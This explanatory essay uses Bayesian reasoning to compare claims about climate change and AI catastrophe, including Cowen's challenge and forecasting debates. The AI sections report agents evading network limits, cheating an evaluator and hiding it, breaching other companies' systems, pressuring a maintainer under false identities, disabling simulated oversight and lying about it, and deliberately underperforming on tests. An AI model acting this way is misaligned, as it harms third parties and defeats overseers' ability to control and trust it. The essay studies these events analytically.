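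Plus Magazine tried to allow for dependence between the two deaths. It multiplied a 1 in 1,303 chance of a first cot death by an estimated chance of about 1 in 100 for a second, which gives about 1 in 130,000 for both. Squaring 1 in 1,303 gives about 1 in 1.7 million, so assuming independence is enough to make the deaths look about thirteen times rarer. The witness's figure was lower still because he started from a rate for families that shared certain characteristics with the Clarks.

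The Royal Statistical Society also pointed out that the rarity of two cot deaths means little on its own, since two murders may be even rarer. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence under each explanation.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often very low. For example, if the errors of equally precise estimates all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, a thousand estimates are worth less than two independent ones. Someone who counts every forecast of AI catastrophe or every climate model as separate evidence should therefore ask how much the forecasts or models have in common.

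Two separate sources usually provide stronger evidence than one source consulted twice, but Landes reports that this fails in a substantial part of Bovens and Hartmann's model. Suppose each source is 50% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable source says "danger" half the time. Two warnings are then 9 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't when they come from separate sources, and 5 times as likely when they come from the same source. But if each source is only 10% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable one says "danger" one time in five, the ratios are 2.4 for separate sources and 3.8 for a single source. This happens because an unreliable source would rarely say "danger" twice by chance, so a repeated warning is some evidence that the source is reliable.

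### Weak evidence and evidence against

After dismissing the models, Ruth thinks the warning about the bees is probably false, but she hasn't found any evidence against it. The field trial still supports it, and 17% is higher than the 9% she started with. The evidence is just too weak to overcome her prior odds.

Ruth's undercutting reason lowers the ratio from 10 down to 1. It can cancel support for a claim but can't push the claim below its prior odds. A rebutting reason adds a new ratio below 1. Ruth would have one if she learned that farmers in the next valley have used the pesticide for years and still have healthy hives.

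Researchers sometimes mistake a statistically insignificant result for evidence against an effect. *How Should We Critique Research?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes small studies of whether the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes people more likely to have accidents. Some of these studies found almost the same effect as larger ones but had too few people for statistical significance, and the researchers took this as evidence against a link. Gwern says they should have concluded the opposite. He suggests asking whether pooling the new result with earlier ones would strengthen or weaken the overall finding.

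Missing evidence counts against a claim if that evidence would probably have appeared by now were the claim true. Suppose beekeepers are warned about a poison, and the chance of finding dead bees this year is 90% if the warning is true and 10% if it is false. The chance of finding none is then 10% if the warning is true and 90% if it is false, so finding none cuts the odds that it is true to a ninth of what they were. But if the poison builds up slowly, the chances of finding dead bees this year might be 1% and 0.1%. Finding some would then multiply the odds by ten, while finding none would lower them by less than 1%. Anyone who treats a lack of early disasters as evidence against a warning should first work out how many early disasters the warning predicts.

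A low prior also differs from poor evidence. Suppose another councillor, Clare, also gives the bee warning odds of 1 to 5. She started at 1 to 1,000 because she thinks pesticides almost never wipe out a whole valley's bees, but she thinks the evidence is good enough for a ratio of 200. New evidence with a ratio of 10 would take both Ruth and Clare to 2 to 1. But if someone discredited all the existing evidence, Ruth would go back to 9% and Clare to 0.1%.

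A tester should therefore ask Ruth whether she is as strict about other models, and ask Clare which other warnings she would give prior odds of 1 to 1,000. If Clare doesn't know her prior odds, she can work backwards. If she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to think the warning as likely to be true as false, her prior odds are 1 to 1,000. *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter in a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, credits the statistician I. J. Good with using probability theory backwards in this way to measure strength of belief.

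### When a criticism changes the conclusion

Every study has flaws, so a determined critic can always find something to object to. Gwern's *How Should We Critique Research?* proposes judging a statistical criticism's importance by the probability that it would change a decision based on the research. Gwern doubts that a criticism is important if correcting the error lowers a probability from 99% to 90%.

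By this rule, if the council acts on any warning that is more likely true than not, Ruth's objection to models matters for the bees but hardly for the dam. A different threshold could reverse this. If banning the pesticide would cost little, the council might ban it at 17% as readily as at 67%. If it will demolish the dam only when it is 99% sure that the dam will fail, the drop from 99.8% to 98% would stop the demolition.

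The rule can mislead people who apply it to one objection at a time. Suppose Martin dismisses Ruth's objection to the dam model because odds of 40 to 1 would remain without it, which is still plenty. He then dismisses an objection to the concrete tests because the leaning wall and the model would still leave 20 to 1, and he could dismiss an objection to the survey for the same reason. But if all three objections are sound, the odds are 1 to 10. In this way, a believer can ignore every criticism of a well-supported claim, yet reject a claim he already doubts because of a single similar criticism. Gwern allows for combinations of criticisms, and anyone using his rule should keep a running total of their effect.

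### When nobody agrees on the ratios

The arithmetic doesn't determine what the ratios should be, and people's estimates can differ widely. Astral Codex Ten compared six people's odds on the origin of COVID-19, which spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Alexander later apologised for how he had presented the most extreme figure, because Miller had given it in response to a figure of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned in the debate. But even the four people who were not debating, two of them judges, differed by a factor of about 50, which Alexander notes is enough to turn 80% confidence in a lab leak into 80% confidence in a natural origin.

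The calculation did help locate the disagreement. In a reply that Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Rootclaim argued that the case for a natural origin depends on a single line of evidence, the early cluster of cases at the market. Rootclaim said that without this cluster, Alexander's numbers would imply a 94% chance of a lab leak. Alexander had put the odds at about 16 to 1 for a natural origin, so he must have given the cluster a likelihood ratio of roughly 250 in favor of a natural origin.

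Alexander still thinks the cluster is strong evidence. He replied that Miller could have raised the same kind of objections to one of Wilf's main points, that the pandemic began in the same city as a major coronavirus laboratory. Alexander was testing whether two pieces of evidence about the same question were held to the same standard.

Small disagreements about the inputs can also have large effects. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) reports that tiny changes in probabilities can change a likelihood ratio drastically, while large changes sometimes barely move it. Suppose evidence has a 90% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false, giving a likelihood ratio of 90. Lowering the 90% to 80% only reduces the ratio to 80, but lowering the 1% to 0.1%, a difference few people can judge by intuition, raises it to 900.

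Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that a likelihood ratio is personal to whoever calculates it, so a juror can't simply adopt an expert's. They want experts who report a ratio to show the range of values that reasonable assumptions produce. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) says that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the method, but agrees that a decision maker shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without further consideration.

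Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number. If reasonable councillors could give the bee model any ratio from 3 to 30, the probability that the bees will die out could be anywhere from 38% to 86%. The same range of ratios for the dam model gives a probability of 99.2% to 99.9%.

People who can't put a number on a method's reliability can still treat it consistently. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) discusses whether to use the same set of probabilities for every observation when several sets might be right. Suppose a computer model makes two predictions about the dam, each with a ratio of 10 if the model is sound and 1 if it is worthless. If the predictions are otherwise independent, the combined ratio is either 100 or 1. To get 10, someone would have to treat the model as sound for one prediction and worthless for the other. Someone who is unsure about a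 whole class of models is inconsistent in the same way if she counts them as sound when they support a claim she believes and as worthless when they support one she doubts.

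## Which claims about climate change are comparable with which claims about AI?

A claim about climate change is comparable with a claim about AI when both go about equally far beyond what people have already observed. Many comparisons don't meet this condition. When the friend at dinner compared global warming with AI catastrophe, the woman could answer by pointing to thermometer readings. But she could have given the same answer if he had asked why she believes in warming and doubts that it will end civilisation. Thermometer readings distinguish a modest claim from an extreme one, whether the extreme claim is about climate change or AI.

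It helps to arrange the claims about each subject from weakest to strongest, like the rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Civilisation could collapse or humanity die out | This could end human control or human life |
| 3 | The harm will be severe | This could cause large-scale harm |
| 2 | Humans are causing it | They sometimes act against instructions |
| 1 | The planet is warming | AI systems are becoming more capable |

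The top two claims on each ladder depend on the second claim, so neither can be more probable than it is. The AI ladder covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out the possibility that people order AI systems to do harm, for which the evidence is different.

The word "could" on the upper rungs needs some care, because almost anything could happen. The useful question is how likely these outcomes are.

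### The evidence on climate change

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation and sends part of it back down. If people add more of the gas, the planet takes in more energy than it gives off until it has warmed enough to restore the balance.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that average warming for 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C above the 1850–1900 average. It also reports that the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between incoming and outgoing energy, has more than doubled since 1976–1995. Scientists track the imbalance with satellites and instruments in the ocean, so it provides a check on the surface thermometers.

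Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C to humans, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Even the bottom of that range is most of the warming. Their three methods for estimating how much each possible cause has contributed all use observed temperatures, and two also use climate model simulations, so they aren't independent lines of evidence. But someone who distrusts the simulations can still use the third method, which works from observed warming and estimates of how strongly each factor heats or cools the planet. The *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* from the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

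Future warming depends partly on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Steven Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) used Bayes' rule to combine three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds and water vapour, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. It found a two-thirds chance that climate sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. A value below 2 °C would be hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age is strong evidence against a value above 4.5 °C.

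These lines of evidence can be wrong for different reasons. A mistake about clouds wouldn't change the temperatures that geologists reconstruct from ice and sediment. Ruth, the councillor who thinks computer models are worthless, would have to reject some of the evidence about climate sensitivity, but she would still have much of it left.

Harm is harder to measure than temperature. The IPCC's *Headline Statements* from its latest synthesis report express high confidence that climate change has already caused widespread losses and damage to nature and people, and very high confidence that the damage escalates with every increment of warming. Carbon Brief's *IPCC wraps up its most in-depth assessment of climate change* (2023) describes the effects of the first 1.1 °C of warming as already deadly. The severity of future harm will also depend on how much fuel people burn and how well they adapt,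 which physics can't predict.

The IPCC's headline statements don't mention the collapse of civilisation. The closest is the finding that unlikely outcomes with very large impacts become more probable as the planet warms. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases, and proposed studying how famine, disease, conflict and extreme weather might combine to bring down societies. They did not estimate the probability of such a collapse.

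Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie answered in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understudied nor overstated* (2022) that climate research already gives too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Both sides could be right, since researchers may have run many simulations of extreme warming and still learned little about whether a society would survive it. The Earth has been much hotter in the past and still supported rich ecosystems, so the strongest version of the claim, that climate change will end all life, is unlikely to be true, though this history is less reassuring about farming and cities.

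People who argue against the top rung sometimes conclude that they have also refuted the third. Curry and DeAngelo, in *A Critique of the Apocalyptic Climate Narrative*, call the risks of warming "manageable, not existential". But a danger can fall far short of extinction and still be unmanageable for many of the people it affects. Curry and DeAngelo support "manageable" by saying there is no evidence of warming-related costs that human resilience and adaptation can't address. The IPCC, however, reports that some ecosystems and regions have already reached limits to adaptation. This disagreement is about the third rung, and rejecting the top rung doesn't settle it.

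### The evidence on AI

The nearest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. It reports that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

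Those findings are based on evidence from before December 2025, and systems have kept improving. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports Anthropic's statement that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. The figure is self-reported, and the amount of code is only a rough measure of capability.

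AI systems are almost certainly becoming more capable, but capability is less well defined than temperature. A system can answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues add that test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

Until 2026, much of the evidence for the second rung came from laboratories. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A critic could fairly object that the wording encouraged this behavior and that the oversight wasn't real.

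That reply is harder to make about what happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, described the incident in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel, with no human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

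Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a separate case from July, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions outside the exercise. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do, so the result doesn't measure how often products on sale would do this.

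The institute published its account on 4 August. The next day, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. This may well be the same episode, in which case counting it again would add no new evidence.

There have been other cases, though. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic has for the fourth time discovered a model accessing another organisation's systems without authorisation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many runs the investigators searched. But the claim on the second rung is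 only that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, and a few well-documented cases are enough to establish it.

The evidence for large-scale harm is much weaker. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data, but that OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. Bengio and colleagues explain that similar behaviour could do more damage elsewhere, depending on how important the systems around an agent are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to a power grid, for example, has many more opportunities to cause harm than one that answers customers' questions. Whether AI or climate change causes large-scale harm therefore depends partly on choices that people have yet to make.

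Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific prediction in a September 2026 essay quoted by IBTimes UK. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, and he predicted only that such a swarm could have this ability. By September 2027, people should at least be able to judge whether agents have become that capable.

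### What counts as losing control

The top rung includes the end of human control, and in 2026 experts seemed to disagree about whether humans had already begun to lose control. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

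Part of the disagreement comes from two definitions of "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a weaker definition, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The summer's events arguably met the weaker definition for a time, but not the stronger one, because OpenAI stopped the activity. Someone who hears that "loss of control" has happened and concludes that the top rung has been observed has switched from the weaker definition to the stronger one.

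But the official assessments have changed quickly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as hypothetical, requiring capabilities well beyond those of existing systems. A year later, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities. They listed three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity. In September 2026, Bengio said in the UN panel's press release that similar conditions had all occurred together in a real system. He co-chairs the panel and chaired the safety report, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

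Neither Bengio and colleagues nor the UN panel says that a catastrophe is likely. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into severe loss of control, and the UN panel does not estimate the probability or timing of such a loss. The case for the most severe claim about AI, like the case that climate change could cause civilisation to collapse, depends on scenarios and on extrapolation from weaker evidence.

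### Which rungs match

The first rungs match fairly well, since measurements support both. The second rungs match less well. People have observed AI agents acting against instructions, but nobody has a theory that predicts when they will do it, and developers can't fully predict what behaviour a training process will produce. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they had a good record of rising temperatures but did not yet know what carbon dioxide does. They could be sure that warming was happening but would have little idea how temperatures would change over the next century.

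On the third rung, the climate claim has much better support than the AI claim, because climate change is already doing widespread damage. Someone can apply the same standard of evidence to both and accept that warming will cause severe harm while doubting that disobedient AI agents will.

The most extreme claims, climate collapse and AI catastrophe, are the closest match in the kind of evidence available, though they still differ. The case for climate collapse depends on how hot the planet will get and how societies will respond. Physics and past climates place limits on the warming, so most of the speculation is about the response. Researchers have no similar limits on how capable AI systems will become, and they know even less about what such systems would do. Doubters can fairly say that this ignorance leaves AI catastrophe with less support, but it also makes catastrophe harder to rule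 out, so it is mostly a reason for a wider range of estimates.

A tester can therefore ask how far up each ladder of claims someone is willing to go. Someone who thinks climate collapse is likely but dismisses AI extinction as "only a scenario" needs to explain why that objection doesn't apply to both. The same applies to someone who does the reverse. The Effective Altruism Forum participant who fears AI and biological threats far more than climate change could be asked for such an explanation. He could answer with evidence about how the two disasters would happen, but evidence about whether the planet is warming would not help him.

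### Does the danger give gradual warning?

Some doubters of AI risk also argue that climate science won over sceptics because it predicts that harm will increase gradually as the planet gradually warms, and people could watch that happen. They reason that if superhuman AI would be catastrophic, slightly weaker AI should already be doing serious damage. If it isn't, they say, the theory of AI risk has failed a test that climate science passed.

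The argument depends on the assumption that harm from AI would grow smoothly with capability, which may be false. A lake that rises to just below the top of a dam does no damage, but another metre of water may flood the valley. Safeguards could similarly contain every AI system fully until one is capable enough to defeat them. Their past success would then be weak evidence that they will contain the next system.

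The warning signs may also become harder to read as AI systems improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Business Standard, citing an Axios report based on anonymous sources, reports that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If that is right, the tests could become less reliable as the danger increases. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because the climate doesn't behave differently when it is being measured.

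The case for an AI catastrophe rests partly on claims that can be tested before any disaster, just as people can measure a lake's water level before it floods. If systems stopped becoming more capable, or if developers found a way to make agents follow instructions reliably, the case would be much weaker. Doubters object that a theory can't be proved wrong if it predicts no visible harm until the moment of disaster. That would be a fair objection if the theory made no earlier predictions.

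Not all effects of climate change come with gradual warning either. The IPCC says that abrupt and irreversible changes become more likely with more warming. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025 and expect it to reach 1.5 °C around 2030. People can use these figures to check the more modest claims about climate change year by year, but the figures are little help in judging whether civilisation would survive 4 °C. So this contrast is also partly between modest claims and claims about catastrophe.

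Whatever warning signs people choose, they have to count the presence of those signs as evidence for the danger and their absence as evidence against it. How much a year without incidents counts against the danger depends on how likely an incident was by then if the danger is real. People who believe AI is dangerous and said that years without incidents proved nothing can't now treat the incidents as strong evidence, unless they expected trouble only from more capable systems. Doubters who cited the years without incidents as evidence against the danger should accept that the incidents are evidence for it.

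### Were the 2026 incidents a warning?

The UN panel has good reason to call the Hugging Face incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. Researchers had described the necessary conditions before the incident, so nobody fitted the theory to the facts afterwards. The behaviour had earlier appeared in laboratories under simulated oversight, but this time it affected another company's real systems. The agents also did some of the things the theory predicts systems with the wrong goals will do, such as trying to hide their cheating.

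The case against starts with the UN panel's own default interpretation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The agents were also taking a hacking test, and according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said their actions were unintended and "a byproduct" of trying to solve it. On this view, the company trained agents to break into computers and failed to contain them properly. The agents caused limited damage, and humans regained control.

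These explanations are compatible. Better locks would probably have prevented the break-in, but they wouldn't explain why the agents tried to hide what they had done. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and that future agents may understand their safeguards well enough to plan around them. The fact that OpenAI stopped these agents is weak evidence against that concern, because more capable agents would be harder to stop. It is also not very reassuring about current safeguards, because the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until the 19th.

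How much the incidents should change someone's mind about the top rung depends on what she already believed about the second. Suppose she thought it 80% likely that AI agents would act against instructions in the real world, and gave the top rung 4%. If the incidents only make her certain of the second rung, her estimate for the top rung should rise to 5%, because 4 divided by 0.8 is 5. By the same calculation, a man who gave the second rung 10% and the top rung 1% should raise his estimate for the top rung to 10%, which leaves him more worried than she is, although he started with more doubt. He may decide that his original figures were careless, but if he stands by both, he has to accept the increase.

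This calculation leaves out some information about the real incidents. The concealment may justify a larger increase in belief, and the limited damage a smaller one. But in most cases, the incidents should raise belief in the top rung much less than belief in the second. They are good evidence that agents can pursue a task in ways nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence about whether such agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down.

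People can also easily mistake ordinary events for warnings. In November 2026, a series of technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that the US homeland security secretary passed on a technology contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank. Climate scientists could make a similar mistake after any heatwave, but they have established methods for separating human influence from natural variation, while people who study AI incidents have far fewer tools for identifying causes.

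More reported AI incidents won't necessarily mean more danger. According to a Eurasia Review article, three US agencies published voluntary practices in October that define a "control incident" as a significant action in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone directing it to. Companies with a name for these events will probably look harder for them and report more. The article calls for a common format that records what the agent was supposed to do, which limit it broke, how people contained it and what damage followed.

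Such records would help investigators tell whether an incident came from weak containment or from a harmful goal in the model. To find out whether the danger is rising, researchers would also need to run the same test on successive models, with the same safeguards and internet access. If the share of runs with unauthorised actions rose with capability, and the agents became harder to contain, doubters would have the kind of gradual evidence that they say persuaded them about the climate. A steady fall in that share over several generations of more capable models would be a reason for believers to worry less.

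## Does the lack of a tested model count against AI risk and not against climate change?

The lack of a tested model is a good reason to doubt AI catastrophe, and about as good a reason to doubt that climate change will cause civilisation to collapse. It is a poor reason to doubt that the planet will keep warming, because climate scientists have published temperature projections since the 1970s and most have been broadly accurate.

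The woman at dinner objected that there is no tested theory of dangerous AI. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made much the same objection to people who fear AI, and he brought up climate change himself.

### Cowen's challenge

In April 2023, Cowen began by asking on his blog, Marginal Revolution, for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Cowen had asked GPT-4 and a number of people who ought to know, and nobody had produced such a paper. He wrote that if the chance of extinction were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He had looked at several papers, including one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and found them "not close to counting". He added that this did not make the claims about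 extreme risk wrong.

Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes the main passage. Cowen said there are models for COVID or climate change that people can look at and decide whether they like, "and then they're tested against data". He said he had found no such model for extinction from AI after some 20 years of serious discussion.

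Cowen has already named a relevant difference between AI risk and global warming. If that difference is real, he can consistently doubt AI risk without doubting global warming.

Cowen was asking for a model that people can inspect and a test of it against data. One reader of the forum post built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned for a while, then rapidly less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reports that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, since anyone can write a model that predicts catastrophe, but it means that a mathematical model alone would not have met Cowen's challenge.

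Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded in a comment on Marginal Revolution that people in his field had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish it as a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against human wishes, and he thought this hypothesis would deserve investigation whether people put its probability at 10% or 90%.

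Cowen also asked what a young person should infer from the absence of refereed models. That depends on how likely such models would be if the danger were real. People who feared AI had two decades and a strong motive to produce one, so the absence is some evidence against the danger. But many real dangers lack the kind of model he wanted. Nobody can calculate the chance that a government will order a nuclear explosion, though physicists can model the explosion itself. Similarly, COVID modellers could describe how an infection spreads through contact but had to guess how people would change their behaviour.

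### Cowen's later statements

In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, Cowen wrote that AI pessimists lack the kind of peer-reviewed research that supports arguments about climate change. He also judged that AI is more likely to lower the total risk of human extinction than to raise it, because better science would help with other dangers. He admitted that we have no scientific way to measure whether the total risk goes up or down. He therefore accepts his own view of AI's effect on extinction risk without a model, even though the lack of a model is part of his reason for rejecting the pessimists' view.

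A skeptic of AI risk can reply that the pessimists should have to provide more evidence because they want to stop a major technology and the skeptic doesn't. This argument about the burden of proof may justify requiring more evidence from the pessimists before governments act, but it doesn't make the skeptic's own claim any more probable.

By August 2026 Cowen was making a different argument. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he urges people who fear AI to buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone, in which case a bet against the market would be pointless. Cowen answered that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the options would pay. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000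 a year on options that pay only in a crash and keeping the rest in ordinary investments. Because few people who fear AI do this, he suspects they don't really expect things to be so bad.

Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Someone can expect a long boom and a small chance of sudden disaster, and put options are a bad buy for that person if the disaster comes without a slump first. Cowen's argument is also mainly about whether the worriers believe what they say, like the charge of hypocrisy against Al Gore. To be consistent, Cowen would have to ask the same question of people who expect climate change to end civilisation and still hold ordinary pensions.

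### Where a probability can come from

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more systematic case than Cowen's in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by appeal to personal judgement.

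Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, the reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with Sherlock Holmes, who announces that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the suspect is smashing six busts of Napoleon, one after another, to find a jewel hidden in one of them. Given a reliable enough theory of what is going on, a forecaster can calculate a probability for something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict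 how much computing power AGI will need from the shaky assumption that it must match the human brain, which has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

Without a tested model, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude. A forecaster with a good track record could still ask to be trusted without explaining her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at forecasting elections isn't evidence of skill at forecasting something so different, and that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks.

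They support the last point with a calculation. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

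The number is so large partly because the two are answering different questions, which makes luck a large factor in the comparison. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, or about a thousand if every event asked about had a true probability below 1%. A forecasting tournament could conceivably ask a thousand such questions, but they would be about ordinary rare events, so it would still be unclear whether the skill carries over to AI.

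Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one extinction risk that can be estimated soundly, an asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests and physics show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. The estimate is possible because the system is purely physical.

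Even the risk from asteroids can only be partly estimated, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. We can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth, but we have no reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect it. Climate change forecasts also have good evidence for the physical part but not for the human part.

### What forecasters can say in reply

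Professional forecasters needn't accept that a probability estimate is worthless without a reference class or a theory. An official who calls a risk negligible is also estimating a probability, but so vaguely that nobody can tell whether she means one in fifty or one in a million. People who give numbers can also work out in advance how much an event should change their minds. For instance, the incidents of 2026 should change someone's mind much more if they thought those incidents very unlikely than if they expected them.

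Successful forecasts of geopolitical events that looked unique don't show that forecasting works for human extinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where wars and failed negotiations provide rough reference classes.

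Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They do not object to academic forecasts of extinction from AI, and they say that such forecasts could in theory become reliable. Yet they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They might answer that someone can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing the size of the risk, as a doctor can know that smoking is bad for a patient without knowing the patient's exact chance of cancer. The doctor knows this from a great many earlier patients, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that AI has no comparable cases.

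Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also rules out most probability estimates for climate collapse. No industrial society has lived through 4 °C of warming, so there is no good reference class, and nobody has a theory of when societies collapse under stress. Someone who says there is a 5% chance that warming will end civilisation is relying on judgement in the same way as someone who says it of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they warn that the methods used to estimate asteroid risk don't carry over to other existential risks.

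### The record of climate projections

The difference Cowen sees between climate change and AI risk is strongest on temperature. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, from 14 models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures recorded after each projection was published. The modellers therefore could not have adjusted their models to fit the results. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with those temperatures.

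A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because the modeller misjudges how much greenhouse gas people will emit. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the planet's energy balance. On that comparison, 14 of the 17 agreed with the observations. The best-known projection, which James Hansen published in 1988, predicted too much warming largely because it assumed people would release more methane and refrigerant gases than they did.

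The early projections are especially good evidence because the modellers predicted warming from physics, and the warming occurred. They were not just extending a recent trend, since the world had not warmed for about three decades when the first projections appeared.

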